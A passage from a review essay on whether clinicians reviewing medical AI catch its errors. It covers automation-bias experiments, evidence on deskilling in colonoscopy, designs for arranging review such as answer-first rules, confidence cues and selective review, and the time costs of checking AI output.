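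The remedy depends on why doctors accept the software's wrong answers. If they trust it too much because it is software, a hospital could teach them to be more sceptical of it. If they would believe the same claim from anyone, they need a quick way to check the facts behind a diagnosis. Either explanation counts against relying on review to catch errors, because the reviewer still passes a wrong answer on to the patient.

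### Wrong suggestions in mammography

An earlier experiment measured more directly how often reviewers correct an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

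The share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly was:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Unlike the physicians in the CORA study, these radiologists saw the AI's answer first, so the formula for review applies to their figures. The last column is the correction rate. The wrongful override rate is 100% minus the middle column, or about 18% for the very experienced group and 20% for the inexperienced one. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than 28% of cases, and the inexperienced radiologists only if it was wrong in more than half.

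These thresholds probably make review look less effective than it would be in a clinic. Choosing the BI-RADS category next to the "correct" one may not change the woman's care. But the correction rates are still strikingly low, since even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never rated mammograms without AI, so the fall in accuracy also doesn't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the radiologists' accuracy above its usual level. If the inexperienced group would have rated 65% of mammograms correctly without AI, for example, wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, not 60.

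The ten correct suggestions at the start gave radiologists some reason to trust the system, but it is unclear how much this mattered. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about Alzheimer's disease, describes research in which physicians were better at accepting correct suggestions than at rejecting wrong ones, and the order of correct and wrong suggestions made no difference.

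Eye-tracking helps explain how radiologists miss AI errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They were less likely to fix their gaze on the cancer, and looked at it for less time. Some of them may therefore not have looked at the cancer long enough to form their own opinion and weigh it against the AI's.

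### Biased predictions and explanations

Software often comes with explanations meant to help clinicians spot its mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in 2023 with 457 clinicians in 13 US states, who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe well enough. Bihorac reports that when clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used did little to reduce this loss.

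This study is stronger evidence of harm than the mammography experiment or the trial in Pakistan because it has a baseline of clinicians working unaided. It still does not isolate automation bias, because no group received the same wrong predictions from a person.

A highlighted area shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not whether that part supports the prediction. A clinician who sees a highlighted area over one lung may find something there that fits the AI's diagnosis and become more confident in that diagnosis. Similarly, in the CORA study, physicians gave up correct answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer.

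*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a trial with real patients. The trial tested whether physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA were copying its assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of physicians without PreA. There were also no significant differences between the two groups in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment they recorded.

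This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weak evidence about errors, because accepting one wrong diagnosis in every 50 patients would hardly change a doctor's average note. The notes could also look the same because the physicians paid little attention to the chatbot.

### Whether doctors learn from outcomes

Doctors who miss an AI's errors at first might notice them after seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they were physicians, across two online experiments. They made decisions about treatment, not diagnosis. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient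 had recovered.

The labels were meaningless, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. It helped both in the first experiment and neither in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
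| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment decisions made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of the others would recover, because more of the first group got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician would have had to compare only the treated patients, whose recovery rate was 70% in both groups.

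The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. About 70% of patients recovered, whatever their label and whether or not they had the drug. Yet the physicians rated the drug fairly effective, and more effective for patients the AI had labelled "high sensitivity". This is perhaps partly because they gave it to most of those patients, so they saw few untreated ones to compare.

These experiments also had no group that received labels from a source other than AI. However, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier, similar experiments with ordinary internet users, which did not present the labels as the work of an AI. In the first new experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable or had a more positive attitude to AI were not significantly more influenced by the labels. Both findings fit the view that people tend to follow labels from any source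 that seems authoritative.

Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the system was untested. That is a fair defence of the physicians' early decisions to treat, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

Clinicians who review AI diagnoses usually get less feedback than these physicians did. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may never learn that the patient had cancer, or may learn it only two years later.

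### Rare errors

The experiments contained far more errors than a good diagnostic system would make. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, even for an equally careful reviewer.

Suppose that a reviewer feels some doubt about half of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Over 1,000 cases, the doubts would divide as follows:

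| AI error rate | Doubts about wrong answers | Doubts about right answers | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 5% | 25 | 48 | 34% |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |

When the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, the reviewer should usually act on a doubt, but when it is wrong in only 1%, ten out of 11 doubts are false alarms. Following up every doubt will then waste a lot of time and may change some correct answers. A reviewer who learns to ignore mild doubts will be right more often, but will let through more of the few errors that remain. Some failures to correct an accurate AI are therefore a reasonable response to its accuracy, not a lapse in attention.

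Attention probably suffers as well, because it is hard to keep searching carefully for something that almost never appears. At the rate in the German screening study PRAIM, a radiologist who read 100 films a day that the software had tagged as normal would find a cancer about once every 77 working days.

Findings the software misses are especially hard to catch, as are omissions in LLMs' treatment plans. If the software leaves a tumour unmarked, the radiologist has to search the whole image unaided to find it.

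### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI use

Even an attentive reviewer needs the skill to recognise an error. Regular use of AI could weaken that skill, an effect called deskilling. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI software analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen.

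The adenoma detection rate is a standard measure of a colonoscopist's performance. It is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on "off" days in the three months after.

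Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but no better than the same doctors had achieved before its introduction.

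Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect how researchers interpret randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy. If the doctors in a trial use AI on some patients and perform worse than usual on the rest, the benefit of AI will look larger than it is.

The study was observational, though, and the centres did many more examinations in the second period (1,382) than in the first (795). Poland had suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have worked faster, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment did not capture. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the first possibility.

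The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time to forget what someone has practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for the software to mark something.

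In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret it more positively, as "skill reallocation". A doctor with reliable software may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers, replying to this and other letters, say their study only generates a hypothesis.

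### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

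| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting fall as large as the one in Poland therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies used different measures.

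Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

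The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group also had more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 examinations at a centre with AI in half its rooms. Like the Polish study, it measured doctors' unaided performance while they continued to use AI, but it covered three years. The 53 doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

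An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that no beginners took part. It also wrongly attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, when that study included only experienced ones.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, reports that in the Japanese data doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. The cancer rate was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, and differences between the patients seem at least as likely an explanation. Cancers are often large, so it would be surprising if AI caused experienced doctors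 to miss half of them.

AI can still improve colonoscopy while doctors are using it. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) studied more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals and found that AI increased adenoma detection for doctors at every skill level, in a comparison with 97 other hospitals. The comparison doctors worked at separate hospitals, so the benefit probably doesn't reflect a loss of skill among doctors who alternated between AI and unaided work. But a doctor can find more adenomas with AI and still become worse at noticing what the software misses.

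### Doctors who learn with AI

Experienced doctors learned to diagnose before they had AI. Trainees who have AI from the start could fail to develop the skill ("never-skilling") or learn the software's mistakes ("mis-skilling"). The Norwegian study does not settle this, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before taking part.

Most of the other evidence comes from students, and how they use AI seems to matter. Bihorac describes a randomized trial by Fan and colleagues whose final stage included 389 fourth-year medical students in China. One AI tool gave answers on request, while another prompted students to explain their reasoning but gave no answers. A week after the students lost access to the tools, the researchers gave them one difficult case to diagnose. Of those who had started with only the tool that gave no answers, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly,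 compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI.

The students without AI did worst, so the trial gives no sign that access to answers left students less able than ordinary study would have. But the test was a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students who enrolled. The trial also measured learning only over a short period, so it doesn't show the effect of years of training with AI.

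Ong and colleagues describe a longer study, by Xin and colleagues, of 372 senior medical students who used diagnostic AI under supervision during a year of hospital placements. Students who used it more later reported understanding AI better, and those who did also reported better critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain why these students seemed to benefit, while the students in Teng's trial did not benefit from accurate AI explanations. The results are hard to compare because Xin and colleagues asked students to rate themselves, whereas Teng and colleagues tested students' diagnoses.

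Some doctors think losing certain skills may not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

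Chehade's example is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it applies poorly to diagnosis if the doctor's job is to check the AI. A surgeon can do without open surgery once the newer technique handles the complications, but a reviewer still needs diagnostic skill to catch the cases in which the software fails. If hospitals require review, they also need to make sure doctors can still diagnose without AI.

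## Ways of arranging the review

If clinicians often miss an AI's errors, a hospital can try changing how they check its output. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that vigilance alone is unreliable and suggest designing clinicians' work to support it. A good design raises the correction rate in the review formula, lowers the wrongful override rate, or sends clinicians only the cases where a check is likely to help.

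### Answering before seeing the AI

A review can require clinicians to answer before they see the AI's suggestion, a kind of rule psychologists call "cognitive forcing". They will then have at least looked at the case and formed an opinion to weigh against the suggestion if it is wrong. This should raise the correction rate, but it may also raise the wrongful override rate if clinicians defend their first answers.

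In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps clinicians when the software malfunctions. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its advice to get worse over time. It was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the advice before they heard each sound, while the other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

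Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the same as the correction rate. That rate was 65% for those who saw the advice first and 52% for those who answered first. With only two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%.

The gap between the groups in the last block could be due to chance, since each had only 24 people, but it is the opposite of what the researchers expected. The unaided first answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, so participants in the answer-first group were giving up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves more than the AI, because their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had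 become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Real software would rarely fail so fast or so completely. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so the wrong advice may not explain the whole result. A real fault would probably be subtler, and a busy clinician would have less time to notice it.

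In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also compared the two orders, AI first and clinician first, with 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. Final accuracy was about the same in both. But more of the doctors who saw the AI's answer first were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images the AI also got right. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians answer first.

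This measure of deference is flawed because it can count a doctor who ignored the AI as deferential. The AI was wrong on only two or three of each doctor's 12 images, and unaided doctors named the right condition 11.5% of the time, so a doctor who ignored the AI would probably have got those images wrong too.

Neither experiment shows that answering first makes the final diagnosis more accurate. In the earlier trial of a redesigned GPT-4 system, doctors did better when they saw the AI's analysis first. Schlicker and colleagues point out that regular unaided practice takes longer but could help clinicians keep their skills, so the rule may still be worth having.

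### Showing how far to trust each answer

When an AI is accurate, most of a reviewer's doubts about its answers are false alarms. A confidence cue is meant to show the reviewer which doubts are worth following up. If it works, the reviewer corrects more errors without rejecting more correct answers.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the earlier trial in Pakistan with planted errors, tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, a traffic light and the average of percentage ratings from three LLMs from other model families.

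According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light comes with a warning to be careful.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on those. That would be a substantial benefit from something a hospital could add to existing software. But the score covers all six cases, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from catching errors and how much from accepting correct advice that physicians would otherwise have rejected. The physicians also saw both kinds of cue together, so the trial didn't test whether the traffic light would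 work without the accuracy figure.

The planted errors may have made the cue look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers put these errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other three LLMs were unlikely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because the case is misleading, the other models may well make the same one. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, and could be more likely to accept it than without the light. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how often this happens.

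### Explaining the answer

Explanations give the reviewer something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of AI advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

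| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

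Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors. The last row supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, which radiologists often followed when its first diagnosis was wrong. They rejected wrong answers about equally often with the reasoning and with the bare diagnosis. Some of the reasoning's advantage must also come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, but it kept one in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

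Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses but were still less accurate than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists disagreed with at most 9% of those correct answers, or about 1.5 cases each. Because they were less accurate overall, they must have corrected fewer than 1.5 of its four errors on average, or less than about 37%. This is roughly half the rate at which they rejected wrong answers.

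The dermatology study tested other kinds of explanation: a highlighted area of the photograph, similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written explanation from an LLM. It also included 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. LLM explanations affected their accuracy the most, raising it by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. When they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6 points, respectively.

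Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students doing the same task did rely on the AI more. But the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so it could not have fallen much. Their larger problem was under-reliance. The AI was right on about 79% of images, but physicians using it put the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time. The right condition was in their top three about 60% of the time, so many of them probably listed the AI's suggestion below their own. LLM explanations did not help with this. Physicians gained slightly less from them than from the prediction alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

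### Reviewing selected cases

The designs described so far are meant to improve the reviewer's performance. Selective review instead changes which cases the reviewer sees. The software gives each answer a confidence score, and a clinician checks only the answers that score below a threshold set by the hospital.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores. As in the earlier example, the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and makes 3% of its correct answers wrong.

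| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 25 | 29 | 54 |
| The 200 least confident | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| 200 chosen at random | 5 | 6 | 51 |

Checking only the fifth of cases in which the AI is least confident removes 30% of the errors, while checking every case makes the results slightly worse than checking none. This reviewer reduces errors only where the AI is wrong more than 5.7% of the time, and the AI is wrong in 20% of the low-confidence cases and 1.25% of the others. The hospital should therefore raise the confidence threshold for review until the next cases it would add have an error rate below 5.7%, and adjust the threshold if some errors do more harm than others.

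The reviewer might also do better than the table suggests, because it is easier to stay alert for errors when they occur in one case out of five than in one out of 20. But low-confidence cases may be hard for people too, which would lower the correction rate.

Selective review does better than the last row only if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Even with a good score, ten confident errors reach patients without review. Some hospitals might accept this for minor conditions but not for cancer.

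Audits can't catch most of those ten errors in time, but they can show whether the software has got worse. Price wants experts to spot-check random samples after a product goes on sale, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He also wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, which would show how it performs when nobody corrects it.

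In the example above, a monthly audit of 100 unreviewed cases would contain about one error. If the software malfunctioned and its error rate on these cases rose to 10%, the audit would contain about ten. The auditors would need to diagnose the cases without seeing the AI's answers, or wait for later test results. Otherwise they could miss the malfunction, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients.

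In *When AI Is Not Enough*, Cai and Zychlinski (2025) study the order in which radiologists should review cases that an AI has already sorted. Their mathematical model has one queue for patients the AI classifies as having a disease and another for those it classifies as healthy. If radiologists read the first queue first, a patient whose disease the AI missed will be in the second and may wait a long time for treatment.

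The model sets each queue's priority according to the cost of delay, the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and how fast radiologists can read the cases. It also includes an anchoring effect, in which radiologists take longer over cases that the AI has misclassified, and this effect can change which queue should come first. The resulting priority policy did better than a widely used alternative in numerical tests, but Cai and Zychlinski did not try it in a hospital. Radiologists in the model still review both queues, so the policy reduces waiting where it matters most without exempting any group of cases from review.

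### Approving the AI's plan before the patient sees it

With delayed approval, the AI interviews the patient but gives no diagnosis or advice. A physician reviews its conclusions later and decides what to tell the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement at Google with a version of AMIE, the company's medical chatbot. It works as follows:

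1. The chatbot asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to choose between them.
2. A second AI program checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain personal medical advice.
3. The chatbot writes a medical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician sees the note, the draft and the full conversation on one screen, and can edit the note and the draft.
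5. The physician either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same ban on giving advice. The supervising physicians, who were more experienced, did not know whether a person or the AI had done each interview.

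The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians were not used to text interviews or to withholding advice, so the study probably understates their ability. The supervising physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the supervisors' edits. This comes close to testing case-by-case review directly, which the trials of doctors using language models did not do. The edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. They improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the other clinicians' in ten. The supervisors had more to correct when the first version was weaker, as the formula for review predicts.

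This doesn't prove that the supervisors introduced more wrong diagnoses than they removed. The raters judged how appropriate the whole list of diagnoses was, and many edits only shortened the AI's long notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for the list. Supervisors and raters may also have had different ideas about what a note is for. Across the ratings of diagnoses and plans, the edits made no statistically significant improvement.

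The supervisors were better at correcting false statements in the notes, such as symptoms the patient never mentioned. They could check these against the conversation on the same screen, which is easier than judging a diagnosis. Missing information was harder to deal with. The AI covered only 64% of the important warning signs listed for each scenario, and some supervisors later said in interviews that they wanted an easier way to contact the patient themselves.

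The opinion article *From digital servitude to AI residents* (2026) proposes combining these designs. AI would prepare routine, low-risk work under general supervision, while clinicians would face deliberate obstacles to quick approval at high-risk steps. This would concentrate clinicians' attention where errors do the most harm, but the article does not test the proposal.

### Which designs have reached real patients

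Selective review has the best evidence from real care. The MASAI trial used AI risk scores to choose which films got a second reader, but at least one person still read every film.

Clinicians in the Nairobi clinics and radiologists using the German safety net also answered before the AI responded, but the studies did not compare this with showing the AI's answer first, so their results don't show whether the order helped. The experiments on confidence cues and explanation formats used only written cases and images.

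Some companies already have clinicians check chatbots that talk to patients. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A GP must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Patients get an answer sooner than they would if a GP had to approve it first, but they may receive wrong advice before the GP catches it, and a GP has to be available throughout.

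Google has tested its delayed-approval system only on actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, but under live supervision. A physician watched each conversation by video call and could stop it if the patient was in distress or at risk of harm. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses without waiting for approval. The physician then corrected any errors before the call ended, and the patient saw staff at their usual clinic within five days.

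The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. That is encouraging, but with so few patients the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to medical records eight weeks later. This figure may be slightly too high, because the clinicians received the list before seeing the patient and it could have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. The study had no unsupervised group and did not compare AMIE's advice before and after a physician's corrections, so it shows that live supervision is workable in a clinic but not how many errors it prevents.

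## What review costs in time and money

A physician who watches every conversation between a patient and a chatbot, as in the Boston study of AMIE, spends as long on each one as the patient does. AI saves clinicians time only if the work it takes over would have taken them longer than checking its answers and settling disagreements. Many studies measure only one of these two amounts of time.

### Faster diagnosis in the ALLIANCE trial

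The ALLIANCE trial (Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, August 2026) measured how long doctors took to diagnose patients with an AI's help. In the trial, 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three published cases in rheumatology, the specialty covering joint, muscle and immune diseases. One case was a 61-year-old man with hearing loss, joint pain and red eyes from Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease. Half of the physicians could use Prof. Valmed, an LLM with European approval for medical use, and the other half used their ordinary sources. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

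| | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Physicians with usual sources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |
| Top diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of physicians was statistically significant. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that before the physicians consulted anything, the two groups' top diagnoses were right in 22.2% and 23.3% of cases. Prof. Valmed therefore helped about as much as an ordinary search, in less than half the time.

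Most of the 112 seconds saved was time the other group spent looking things up. The trial did not separately measure how long physicians took to check the AI's answers. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% with Prof. Valmed, well above their accuracy, and an exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance. Part of the saving may therefore come from checks that some physicians skipped.

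An earlier rheumatology trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues had the opposite result. Medical students with an LLM took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 seconds for students with conventional resources, but they were more accurate than both those students and the LLM alone. Together, the two trials show that a hospital can't assume it will get both the speed of one and the accuracy of the other. They don't prove that slower use of AI is better, because they differed in their participants and software.

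Average savings can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI cut one reader's median time per case from nine seconds to three. Several others saved less than a second, and two had no meaningful change. Diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly.

### Time spent settling disagreements

Breast screening provides better measurements of checking time because programmes record how long each reading takes. When two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, other readers decide in a step called arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an average of 25 seconds for a single reading and 132 seconds for an arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI therefore saves 25 seconds per woman, but each additional disagreement adds more than two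 minutes.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested AI on past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate a net saving of 40% of reading time, counting each arbitration as five readings. That percentage leaves the original arbitrations out of the starting total, and including them lowers the saving to about 34%.

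Arbitration is also a check on the AI. If the centres had recalled every woman whom either the AI or the first reader flagged, they would have recalled 11.8% of the women without cancer. Arbitration reduced this to 3.2%, sparing about 3,900 women a needless recall. But the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged as having cancer. Of these, 80 were diagnosed only after symptoms appeared or at the next screening. The arbitrators often had good reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers could compare locations.

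Reading mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres for *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* Allowing a generous minute per reading, they found that two readers per mammogram took up 9% of the radiologists' total working time. Replacing one reader with AI would save half of that, or 4.5%.

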